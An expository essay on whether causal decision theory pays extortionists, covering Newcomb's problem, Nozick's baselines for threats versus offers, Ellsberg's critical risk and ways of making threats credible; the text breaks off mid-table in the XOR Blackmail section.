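# Paying Threats and Exploitative Prices under Causal Decision Theory

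## Causal decision theory and the problem of demands

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. CDT's main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), according to which a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on learning that she performs it.

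Critics of CDT say that an agent who follows the theory pays extortionists, and pays a sole seller nearly everything a good is worth to him, which gives other people good reason to exploit him. Judging this complaint requires working out what the theory recommends when someone makes a demand, and that depends on the exact form of the rule.

### Expected utility and the causal rule

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without studying, and −2 to failing without studying. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies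 and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Studying changes how likely she is to pass. She therefore can't conclude that she shouldn't study just because she would have more fun not studying, whether she is going to pass or fail.

The phrase "if she studies" is ambiguous in a way that is harmless here but causes trouble in other cases. An act can make an outcome more probable by helping to cause it, or merely by being evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, an observer should become slightly more confident that the second will too, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

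In CDT only the first kind of connection counts. Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea in a letter of 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print. For each act, Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, would have a person ask what would happen if he performed it. As a formula:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(O would follow if the agent did A) × u(O)

Here A is an act, O stands for each possible outcome in turn, u(O) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means that one adds up the products. EDT differs only in the probability:

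EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

P(O | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of O given A. It is higher when A is good evidence for O, whether or not A causes O.

David Lewis's version in *Causal decision theory* (1981) makes the "holding fixed" easier to see. The agent lists the hypotheses she takes seriously about how the things she cares about depend on her present acts, and gives each a probability. To evaluate an act, she works out how well it does under each hypothesis and takes the probability-weighted average. The probabilities stay the same from one act to the next, because choosing an act does not alter which hypothesis is true. Philosophers still argue over the details of these formulations and even over the name. Brian Hedden has recently defended "counterfactual decision theory" as a distinct and better view, while Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision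 Theory*, replies that the founders of CDT all held counterfactual theories already. We can set aside the differences between the versions for the cases below.

### What Newcomb's problem holds fixed

CDT and EDT lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. He put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

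Suppose she thinks the forecast is 95% likely to be right and values money in proportion to its amount. Under EDT, taking the opaque box alone is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only the opaque box.

CDT instead treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty and nothing the agent does now will change that. Let p be her probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever the value of p. An agent who has decided to take both boxes may well be almost certain that the opaque one is empty, but that makes p close to zero in both sums.

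*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether or not the million is there, so the agent knows her advice without hearing it. Defenders of one-boxing answer that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and that it is odd to call the second group the rational one. Causal theorists reply that one-boxers got rich because of the options they faced, much as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers but not because of where they sit. After more than fifty years, neither side has persuaded the other.

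### Acts and policies

The one-boxers' better results do matter to a causal decision theorist when she is deciding whether to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. If she knew in advance that she would meet the predictor, and could train herself to take one box, the training would affect the prediction and therefore the money, so CDT can recommend it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a defender of the theory may hold that it is rational to acquire a disposition to take one box but still irrational to take one box when making the choice.

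We can evaluate either an agent's act or her policy. An act is what she does in the situation she is in. A policy is a rule that fixes what she does in every situation she might face, including ones that never come up. Game theorists call this a strategy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a complete plan that specifies a player's choice at each point where she might have to make one. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the related question of which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it gains the most utility over its lifetime. The answer depends partly on how other people treat agents with that rule. An agent already facing a choice does not have the engineer's option of choosing a rule, because she can perform an act now but cannot now carry out all the other choices that make up a policy.

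A two-move game from Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), a set of lecture notes on the use of force, shows how much the two evaluations can differ. It also introduces backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first by assuming a rational choice at each move. The game has two players, North and South. North moves first and either escalates a crisis or holds back. South sees North's move and then chooses between the same two options.

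| North | South | North's payoff | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates | Escalates | −5 | −5 |
| Escalates | Backs down | 1 | −1 |
| Holds back | Escalates | −1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

If North has escalated, South backs down, because backing down gets South −1 and escalating gets −5. If North has held back, South escalates, because that gets South 1 rather than 0. North can predict both responses, so North expects 1 from escalating and −1 from holding back. North therefore escalates, South backs down, and South ends with −1.

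Suppose South announces a policy of escalating no matter what. If North believes this, it expects −5 from escalating and −1 from holding back, so it holds back and South gets 1. As a policy, this is better for South than the result of backward induction. But if North escalates anyway, South must choose between −5 and −1, and the announcement doesn't change either payoff. Slantchev concludes that the threat is not credible and that a rational North should ignore it.

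"North holds back, South always escalates" is still a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is only because South never has to carry out the threat when North holds back. Backward induction rules it out by checking what South would do if North did not hold back.

CDT is a rule for one agent's choice, given her beliefs. Backward induction adds the assumption that each player knows the payoffs and expects later choices to be rational. Someone who accepts CDT can still doubt that the other player reasons this way.

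### Alice's button

The running example of a demand comes from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button. If she presses it, Bob loses everything and she loses $500. She tells him that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target.

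There are up to three moves. Alice first decides whether to make the demand. If she doesn't, the interaction ends and both keep what they have. If she does, Bob pays or refuses, and Alice then presses the button or leaves it alone. There are therefore five possible endings. Making the demand does not in itself make Alice worse off, nobody else is watching, and the two will not meet again.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
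|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no demand | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays, and Alice leaves the button alone | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob pays, and Alice presses anyway | $10,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, and Alice leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In the button case, critics object that an agent who follows CDT will pay threateners. Suppose Bob is convinced that Alice will press the button if he refuses and won't if he pays. She has already made the demand, so he must treat it as fixed. Paying leaves him with $9,000 and refusing leaves him with nothing, so he pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* agrees that a causal decision theorist gives in to a threat that is credible enough. If Alice foresees this, she has a reason to make the demand. The critics add that if she had known Bob would refuse, she would have had nothing to gain from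 threatening him, and he would still have his $10,000. The same reasoning applies to demands larger than $1,000. If Bob is just as convinced when she asks for $9,000, paying leaves him with $1,000, which is still better than nothing.

But the argument depends heavily on Bob's conviction that Alice will carry out her threat. Pressing the button after a refusal would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so Bob may reasonably ask why she would do it. The essay suggests that a threatener who follows CDT might be unable to commit herself to carrying out such a threat, in which case CDT would leave Bob open to credible threats but also prevent Alice from making them. Much also depends on whether Alice can predict Bob's response. Her prediction is central for those critics of CDT who favour functional decision theory, which says that an agent should choose the best output for her decision procedure,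 taking into account everywhere that someone runs or predicts it.

The other form of the charge is that an agent who follows CDT will pay whatever a sole seller asks. Suppose that Alice has no button but owns something worth $10,000 to Bob that nobody else can supply. His reservation price, the most he would pay rather than go without, is $10,000. She offers it for $9,999 and says she will not haggle. If he believes her, buying leaves him $1 better off than walking away, so under CDT he buys. The case resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Critics find this result as objectionable as paying a blackmailer, because nearly all the benefit of the trade goes to the party stubborn enough to name an extreme price.

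*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the payoffs of extortion as equivalent to those of bargaining over the gains from a trade, with the target in effect buying the threatener's restraint. A sale is still not a threat, but whether a seller would refuse a lower offer needs as much scrutiny as whether a blackmailer would carry out a threat. If the good is worth only $500 to Alice, turning down a counter-offer of $6,000 would cost her $5,500, so Bob needs some reason to think that she would do it.

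## Telling a threat from an offer

Bob might protect himself from Alice and her button with a policy of refusing every demand, but he would then also turn down good trades. If someone asked $6,000 for something worth $10,000 to him, he would refuse and miss a gain of $4,000. For a policy of refusal to be useful, Bob needs a way to tell threats from offers.

In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) compared a case of blackmail with an ordinary sale and admitted that he couldn't formalise the difference. When a commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked why the distinction was more than a decision about how to use a word, Armstrong answered that he wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but still allow negotiation.

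Threats and offers have the same form, since in both the proposer says he will do one thing if the other party complies and another if he doesn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". The usual method of telling them apart is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the outcome he would have had without the proposal. If Bob doesn't pay Alice, he ends with nothing, and his baseline is $10,000, so she is threatening him. If a customer doesn't pay a travel agent, he gets no holiday, but he wasn't going to get a free holiday anyway, so the agent is making an offer.

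### Nozick's two baselines

Much of the modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick compares a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what one would predict or what morality requires. The two usually agree, but they differ in his best-known example, which Kiener quotes in *Coercion*. An owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says that he won't beat him the next day if the slave performs some act. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's rule is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a morning without a beating, so the owner is threatening him.

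In another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 tells her that today she must also perform a disagreeable task. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* notes that Nozick switches baselines here. Morality presumably requires the supplier to sell her nothing, and measured against that baseline his proposal would be an offer. Nozick instead treats it as a threat, because she would normally get the dose for $20 alone. His rule about preferences explains the switch, because the addict would prefer the usual sale to no sale.

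Extending the rule has odd consequences. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and against that baseline an employer who says he will fire idlers is making a coercive threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against Gorr's view. Alan Wertheimer uses only the moral baseline, so that a threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than he ought to be. Blackmail is a difficult case for this view. Suppose someone says he will report a criminal to the police unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. The criminal has no right to escape a report, so the report wouldn't leave him worse off than he ought to be. Some philosophers therefore add, as Kiener explains, that a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties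 a permissible act to a demand that isn't properly connected to that act.

The predicted baseline handles price rises badly. A lecture handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), describes a shop that sells bread for 10 lira for a year and then raises the price well above inflation. Its customers are worse off than they expected, but surely the shop has just made them a worse offer. Harry Frankfurt raised a similar objection and proposed comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), calls this the subtraction baseline. Without the shop, its customers couldn't get bread from it at any price, so the new price is still an offer.

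### The proposer's motives and costs

We can also look at why the proposer is in a position to do harm. Suppose a man plays loud music every evening but will turn it down for $10, and a quiet evening is worth $30 to his neighbour. He may play it because he loves loud music, or so that people will pay him to stop. Either way, the neighbour can put up with the noise or pay $10 for quiet. But the music lover would play even if nobody could pay him, whereas the other man would have no reason to. So the neighbour benefits from the music lover's willingness to take money, but would be better off if the other man had never thought of asking for it.

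This suggests testing whether the proposer would do the harm if payment were impossible. Oscar Cunningham suggested a similar test in the discussion under Armstrong's post. He defined a commitment as blackmail if it makes the target wish he had visibly committed himself earlier to not doing what the blackmailer wants. Armstrong replied that every example he had come up with, including sales, fitted this definition. A buyer facing a firm price of $9,999 may well wish he had committed himself to paying no more than $6,000.

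But that buyer does not wish he had committed himself to paying nothing, because then he would go without the good, whereas Bob does wish he had committed himself to paying nothing over Alice's button. We can therefore distinguish sales from threats again by asking what would happen if the payer refused to pay any price.

The test still gives some results that many people will dislike, because it picks out demands that a known policy of refusal would discourage, and some of those demands are fair. For example, a woman who does all the housework in a shared flat might tell her flatmate that she will stop unless he does half. If he were incapable of housework, she would carry on as before, so the test counts her demand as a threat, even though most of us would take her side.

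Another test for a threat is whether the proposer created the danger in order to get paid. One photographer catches an adulterous couple in the background of a street scene. A magazine will pay him $200 for the picture, and he offers it to the couple for $300. Another photographer waits outside hotels for such couples and takes pictures that nobody else would buy. Only the second took his picture in order to charge the couple for it.

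Suppose an employer offers a destitute islander a job for very little pay while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. David Zimmerman counts this offer as coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in stopping the boats, and that the job offer merely exploits it.

These two tests give different answers if the photographer of the street scene has no magazine to sell to. He didn't take the picture to make money from the couple, but he would throw it away if they couldn't pay. For a couple deciding on a policy, what he would do now matters more than how he got the picture, because he has no reason to publish it if he knows they won't pay. His intentions may not matter much. Perhaps photographers wander the city with no plan to charge anyone, but only those who happen to work near hotels earn enough to stay in business. None of them created the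 danger to get paid, but a general policy of not paying would still leave fewer of them near hotels.

In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, emphasised what the proposer would lose by carrying out the threat. A blackmailer who would lose something by publishing letters wouldn't bother to publish them if his target ignored such threats. Yudkowsky would call this blackmail even if the demand were only for an evening's conversation. The test works for Alice and her button, but not for a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks $10,000 to spare one.

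This test can also make a hard bargainer look like a blackmailer, since Alice would lose by holding out for $9,999 when Bob offers $6,000 for her good. The cases do seem to differ, because holding out would leave her with the good and no worse off than when she started, whereas pressing the button would leave her poorer. But that comparison uses her starting position as a baseline for measuring her loss.

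### Armstrong's default point

In Armstrong's view, the difference between extortion and trade seems to depend on the default point, which the parties treat as the zero of the transaction. A government can tell a shopkeeper that paying his taxes will get him police protection from criminals, or that it will stop the police from smashing up his shop. Armstrong held that the future if he pays could be the same in both cases, and so could the future if he doesn't. A thief who offers to sell a man back his property has likewise moved the default by stealing it.

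Kennaway saw a plain difference. A threat leaves the target worse off than if nobody had made it, whether he gives in or refuses, while a buyer who rejects a sale is where he was before. Armstrong replied that a seller who commits to rejecting low bids also leaves the buyer worse off than he would have been without the commitment. In his example, the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation from extinction will accept no less than 99.9% of the civilisation's value, and the buyer is free to refuse. Armstrong concluded that the difference seems to be one of degree.

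Kennaway also insisted that the default was an objective fact, the state of things before the negotiation. Vladimir Nesov replied with the example of a landslide that is already heading for someone's uninsured house when the negotiation begins. The house is still standing, but things are about to get worse for reasons unrelated to the negotiation. Nesov asked what distinguishes the landslide from the other party's decision-making. If the default includes whatever was already going to happen, we need a reason to exclude what the other party was already going to do.

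People also disagree in good faith about defaults. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default. The Soviets assumed by default that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as the one making threats.

Cunningham came to think the whole problem was one of dividing gains. Suppose a seller values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000. A sale creates £991 for them to divide. Now suppose a man holds letters that incriminate both him and a woman, and publication would cost him £100 and her £500. Destroying the letters rather than publishing them creates a gain of £600. The obvious division gives him £100 and her £500, which is what happens if he destroys them without asking for anything. If he asks her for £50, he is seeking more than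 his obvious share, so she can refuse for the same reason she would refuse an unfair price.

Game theorists call such an obvious division a Schelling point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose without discussing it. Another commenter, wedrifid, proposed, about two-thirds seriously, that deciding to reject a split in an ultimatum game feels from the inside like calling something blackmail.

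This approach has the advantage of covering both the blackmailer and the seller who asks $9,999. But people who disagree about the default will often disagree about which division is obvious, so the difficulty remains. Economists had a similar difficulty in the 1960s and 1970s, when they argued about whether extortion undermines the Coase theorem. Roughly, the theorem holds that people who can bargain freely over a nuisance will reach an efficient arrangement whoever has the legal right. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect...’ the Coase theorem, the extortion problem*, argues that the economists' conclusions depended on the assumptions each economist built into the model.

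### The water seller

A traveller with $10,000 is dying of thirst in a desert. The only person with water asks $9,000 for a bottle. The seller did nothing to cause the traveller's thirst, and if he gets no money he will ride on and keep the water.

The table applies the tests to this case and the earlier ones. I assume the man who plays music for money has only just started and dislikes the noise himself, and that the photographer outside the hotel would lose a little by publishing. I measure losses from the proposer's starting position.

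| Case | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline | Harm even if payment were impossible? | Danger created for payment? | Harm costly to the proposer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music for pleasure | Offer | Threat if there is a right to quiet | Yes: offer | No: offer | No: offer |
| Music for money | Threat | Threat if there is a right to quiet | No: threat | Yes: threat | Yes: threat |
| Accidental photograph, magazine will buy | Offer | Threat if there is a right to privacy | Yes: offer | No: offer | No: offer |
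| Photographer lies in wait | Threat | Threat if there is a right to privacy | No: threat | Yes: threat | Yes: threat |
| Water seller | Depends on local custom | Threat if there is a duty to help | Yes: offer | No: offer | No: offer |

Nozick discussed a drowning man whose rescuer wants something in return, and the water seller case raises the same difficulty. The demand for $9,000 is a threat if people in this desert normally give water to the dying, since the traveller would then expect to get some, and an offer if they normally ride past. If the seller also has a moral duty to help, the baseline of what normally happens and the baseline of what morality requires can give opposite answers. Nozick's rule would then make the proposal a threat, because the traveller prefers the baseline on which he gets water.

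The seller is making an offer by Frankfurt's subtraction baseline, since the traveller would die without him. But Frankfurt allows that withholding a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has someone in his power. According to the handout on Frankfurt, this happens when the recipient can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair price. The traveller meets all three conditions at $9,000 but probably not at $5, so on Frankfurt's account the seller can turn an offer into a threat by raising his price.

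Another test is what the seller would do if payment were impossible. The seller in the table would let a penniless traveller die, so he is making an offer. A kinder seller would give water to anyone who really couldn't pay, and withholds it from this traveller only because he hopes for money. Strangely, this means the kinder seller is making a threat. Although the test is a poor guide to which seller deserves blame, it is a good guide to which one a policy of refusal would work on. A traveller known never to pay would get free water from the kinder seller but die beside the callous one. The callous seller does have a duty to help, but refusing to pay him for that reason wouldn't save the traveller.

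An agent who follows CDT can choose without settling whether she faces a threat or an offer. If the music will continue unless she pays, and paying has no further effects, then paying $10 for quiet worth $30 leaves her $20 better off whatever the player's motive. His motive matters to her only as evidence about what he will do. A man who dislikes his own music may stop if she refuses, or start again tomorrow if she pays, and she should weigh those effects too. But someone who adopts a policy of refusing threats needs a way to tell them from offers, because she has to decide in advance which demands the policy covers.

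## When causal decision theory pays a threatener

Bob needs a view about what Alice will do with the button, but he doesn't have to decide whether her demand is a threat or an offer. Let q be the chance that she presses the button if he refuses, and p the chance that she presses it if he pays.

If Bob refuses, he keeps $10,000 unless Alice presses, so refusing is worth 10,000 × (1 − q). If he pays, he keeps $9,000 unless she presses, so paying is worth 9,000 × (1 − p). Under CDT he pays if the second figure is larger, which is the case when

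10,000q > 1,000 + 9,000p

If Bob is sure that paying will protect him, p is 0 and he pays if q is above 0.1. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice will press whether or not he pays, p and q are both 0.5. Paying is then worth $4,500 and refusing $5,000, so he refuses, even though he thinks he has a 50% chance of losing everything.

An equivalent condition is 10,000(q − p) > 1,000(1 − p). The left side is the loss that Bob expects his payment to prevent. The right side is the payment's expected cost, which is a little less than $1,000 because he would lose that money anyway if Alice pressed regardless. So the danger Alice poses justifies paying her only if the payment would make her much less dangerous.

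The table shows how high q must be before Bob pays, for demands of different sizes.

| Alice demands | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | above 0.10 | above 0.19 | above 0.55 |
| $5,000 | above 0.50 | above 0.55 | above 0.75 |
| $9,000 | above 0.90 | above 0.91 | above 0.95 |

People who discuss threats tend to concentrate on q, but the economist Thomas Schelling also considered p. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he argued that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the victim can avoid the harm by complying. Alice still has her button after Bob pays, and the payment doesn't stop her from asking for more. Bob would then have $9,000, so if he trusted her to stop after a second $1,000, he would pay again if q were above 1/9. The example rules this out by stipulating that the two won't meet again, but someone facing a real threat would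 have to allow for further demands.

In the plain button case, an evidential decision theorist would use the same values of p and q as a causal decision theorist, and so would pay in the same circumstances. This is because Bob's answer reaches Alice before she acts, and it is evidence about her behaviour only because it affects her behaviour.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

The reasoning is older than either theory. In March 1959 the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a series of public lectures in Boston on the art of coercion. The first lecture, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), represented a threat as a game with a payoff matrix. The victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts the victim's choice or punishes him.

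One of Ellsberg's examples came from a newspaper report of the previous December. A "little old lady" in a New York bank passed the teller a note saying she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. There was a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge, and he gave her $3,420.

Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates the analysis with made-up numbers for the damage to the victim. If he resists, he loses 100 if the threatener punishes him and nothing if she doesn't. If he complies, he loses 20. When the chance of punishment is q, resisting has an expected loss of 100q, so he should comply if q is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In this example the victim loses 20 by complying whatever the threatener does next, so p is in effect 0. On the same assumption, Bob's critical risk is 0.1.

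Ellsberg also applied the idea to nuclear war. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a Soviet government deciding whether to wait or to launch a surprise attack on the United States. Waiting leads to the best outcome if the Americans don't attack and the worst if they do, and striking first comes in between. The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which the Soviets would be indifferent:

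critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first)

Bob's threshold has the same form. His best outcome is to refuse and keep $10,000, his worst is to refuse and lose everything, and paying leaves him with $9,000. His critical risk is therefore (10,000 − 9,000) / (10,000 − 0) = 0.1.

The formula separates what the victim stands to lose from what he believes about the threatener. Alice can therefore try to convince Bob that she is more likely to press, or she can ask for less, which lowers the probability he needs before he gives in. Carter (2011), in *The GOP*, recounts another of Ellsberg's bank robberies, in which the robber demands $5,000 and threatens to set off a hand grenade if he doesn't get it. The teller pays. The robber then notices that there is more money than he had thought and demands the rest, but the teller refuses.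 The teller could refuse the second demand without having changed his mind about the grenade. If Bob thinks that q is 0.4 and p is 0, he will likewise give Alice $1,000 but not $5,000.

In the acid case, the teller's critical risk was so low because the money belonged to the bank and he lost very little by complying.

### When both parties follow CDT

The calculation so far takes Bob's estimate of q as given. But Alice's threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would leave her much worse off. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprint of a column by the economist Tim Harford, makes the same point about the bank teller. A quick-thinking teller might have reasoned that after a refusal the lady's best option was to pick up her glass and try another bank, since throwing the acid would only get her a longer prison sentence.

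Suppose that Alice also follows CDT, cares only about her own money, and cannot commit herself in advance. We can then find p and q by backward induction. If Bob has refused, Alice ends up with $9,500 if she presses and $10,000 if she doesn't. If he has paid, she ends up with $10,500 if she presses and $11,000 if she doesn't. She doesn't press in either case, so p and q are both 0. If Bob knows all this, he refuses, because paying would cost him $1,000 without changing what Alice does. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has nothing to gain from the demand.

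A causal decision theorist ignores a threat if he knows that the threatener is also a causal decision theorist and has no way to commit to carrying it out. "CDT pays blackmail" is therefore too simple. In this case, *Factors of extortion scenarios* correctly suggests that people could ignore such threats.

The argument needs Bob to be fairly confident, though not certain, that Alice won't punish a refusal. He will still refuse if he thinks there is a 5% chance that she will, but he will pay if he thinks the chance is 15%. The critical risk is lower for smaller demands, and would be only 0.01 for a demand of $100, so Alice could exploit quite small doubts about her rationality by asking for very little.

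Retaliation faces the same difficulty as the original threat. In another of the essay's examples, Bob has his own button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost to him of $1,000. If he were certain to use it after she pressed hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500 rather than $500. But once she has pressed hers, retaliating would put him $1,000 in debt and recover nothing. If Bob follows CDT and hasn't committed himself to retaliating, he won't do it, so Alice can ignore his button just as he can ignore hers.

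One causal decision theorist can sometimes extort money from another. Under CDT, Alice won't carry out a pointless threat when the time comes, but she can arrange beforehand for the threat to be worth carrying out, or for the choice to be out of her hands. If such an arrangement will cause Bob to pay $1,000 and costs her less than that, CDT recommends it.

### Making a costly threat believable

Ellsberg listed four ways a threatener can make a costly threat plausible. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that a threatener might actually be irrational, as he thought Hitler was. Each of these raises q in a different way, and only some leave p at 0.

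The simplest way for Alice to bind herself is to give up the final decision. She could connect the button to a timer that presses it at noon unless Bob's money has arrived, and make it impossible for herself to override the timer. Her preferences at noon would then no longer matter. If Bob believes that the timer works and that his payment will stop it, q is 1 and p is 0, and he pays.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example involving a computer virus. A researcher releases a virus that will lie dormant for a day and then cause a market crash, unless a trading program that he has targeted sends him $100 million. The crash would cost him and the program at least $150 million each. If the loss is exactly $150 million, the program's critical risk is 100/150, or two-thirds, and the virus raises q to 1 without anyone having to make an irrational choice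 later. (The researcher also predicts whether his target will pay, as does the blackmailer in a similar case called Mechanical Blackmail.)

Alice could use a forfeit instead. Suppose she deposits $600 with a lawyer, who will give it to charity if Bob refuses and she then doesn't press the button, and will return it otherwise. After a refusal, pressing leaves her with $9,500 and not pressing leaves her with $9,400. Under CDT she therefore presses. If Bob pays, she gets her deposit back and pressing would still cost her $500, so she doesn't press. Backward induction now gives q = 1 and p = 0, and Bob pays. Alice finishes with $11,000, less the lawyer's fee.

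Any forfeit above $500 would work, provided that Bob learns of it before he answers. Carter explains that a victim is more likely to believe a threat if the threatener would lose a lot by backing down, but also describes the risk of this approach. If Bob refuses anyway, perhaps because he has misunderstood the arrangement, Alice must either give up $600 or spend $500 on ruining him. The timer would also cost her $500 in that case.

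Spite can weaken a threat by removing the threatener's reason to spare a victim who pays. Suppose Alice would enjoy ruining Bob as much as she would enjoy having another $800. Pressing the button costs her only $500, so she now gains by pressing it whether Bob refuses or pays. Both p and q are 1, and Bob has no reason to pay because she will ruin him either way. Schelling made the same point about enemies whose interests are completely opposed. If our opponent's pain were our greatest delight, we would hurt him, and he couldn't buy us off. The man who enjoys blowing up cars has the same problem, unless the car's owner can trust him to keep a bargain.

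A threatener who resents being refused is much more effective. If Alice would enjoy ruining Bob only when he had turned her down, q is 1 and p is 0. She doesn't need a timer or a lawyer, because the refusal itself changes what she wants. A threatener whose strong sense of honour makes her carry out whatever she has announced would have the same effect on Bob. He pays such people because of what they would do, whether or not their reasons are good.

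Bob may not know which kind of Alice he faces. Suppose there are 100 Alices, 12 of whom would press out of resentment if he refused. The other 88 care only about money and would never press. All 100 make the demand, since they lose nothing by trying, and Bob can't tell them apart. For him q is 0.12 and p is 0, which is just enough to make him pay. The 88 then collect their $1,000 without being angry or having committed themselves to pressing.

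A threatener can gain in this way by appearing irrational, which is why *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter by Schelling, calls it a paradox of deterrence that being fully rational, or having a reputation for it, doesn't always help. If everyone knew for certain that Alice was one of the 88, she would get nothing. Harford makes a similar point about the lady with the acid, whose glass turned out to contain tap water when the police arrested her during a second robbery. Someone of her age who tries to rob a bank with a glass has already shown that she is a little unusual, and small doubts of this kind can have a large effect.

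The threatener also doesn't need to promise certain punishment. In Schelling's account of the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the West stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary didn't seem worth the risk. The West did so without believing that the Soviet Union was stronger or would suffer less in a war. In Ellsberg's terms, the West's estimate of the danger was above its critical risk.

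Schelling emphasized threats that create a shared risk, which people now call brinkmanship. Each party raises the risk of a disaster for both, without knowing exactly what will trigger it, and hopes that the other will back down first. Alice could similarly connect her button to a device that has a one-in-five chance of pressing it if Bob refuses. A q of 0.2 is twice what she needs, and the expected cost to her of a refusal falls from $500 to $100. She still has to commit to using the device, but she may find it easier to commit to a small risk than to a certain loss.

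If the harm comes in pieces, Alice can also show commitment by carrying out part of the threat, a method listed in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Suppose each press destroyed $1,000 of Bob's money and cost her $50. One press would be weak evidence that she was willing to go on, and a purely selfish Alice might press once for that reason. Someone who was bluffing would have the same motive. According to the essay, this method doesn't work for threats that can be carried out only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. Such threats are hard to make believable.

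Ellsberg didn't think anyone could learn from his analysis how to succeed at blackmail. The payoffs and risks are both people's estimates, and he concluded that influencing them was an art rather than a matter of logic. CDT's recommendation in any particular case therefore depends heavily on psychology. Bob's beliefs about Alice mostly determine whether he pays, and CDT has no special rules for what he should believe.

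### XOR Blackmail

In the cases so far, paying helps because it changes what the threatener does. In other cases, paying changes nothing, but the victim would be glad to learn that he was going to pay. EDT recommends paying in these cases and CDT recommends refusing, so here the evidential theorist seems to be the one open to exploitation.

The best-known example is XOR Blackmail, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses against EDT. "XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but scrupulously honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the following is true: the house has no termites and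 she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. In the letter, he asks for the money and explains that he sent it because this condition was met. She has just opened the letter and must decide whether to pay.

If his forecasts are always right, there are four possibilities.

| | She would pay on receiving the letter | She would refuse on receiving the letter |
|---|---|---|
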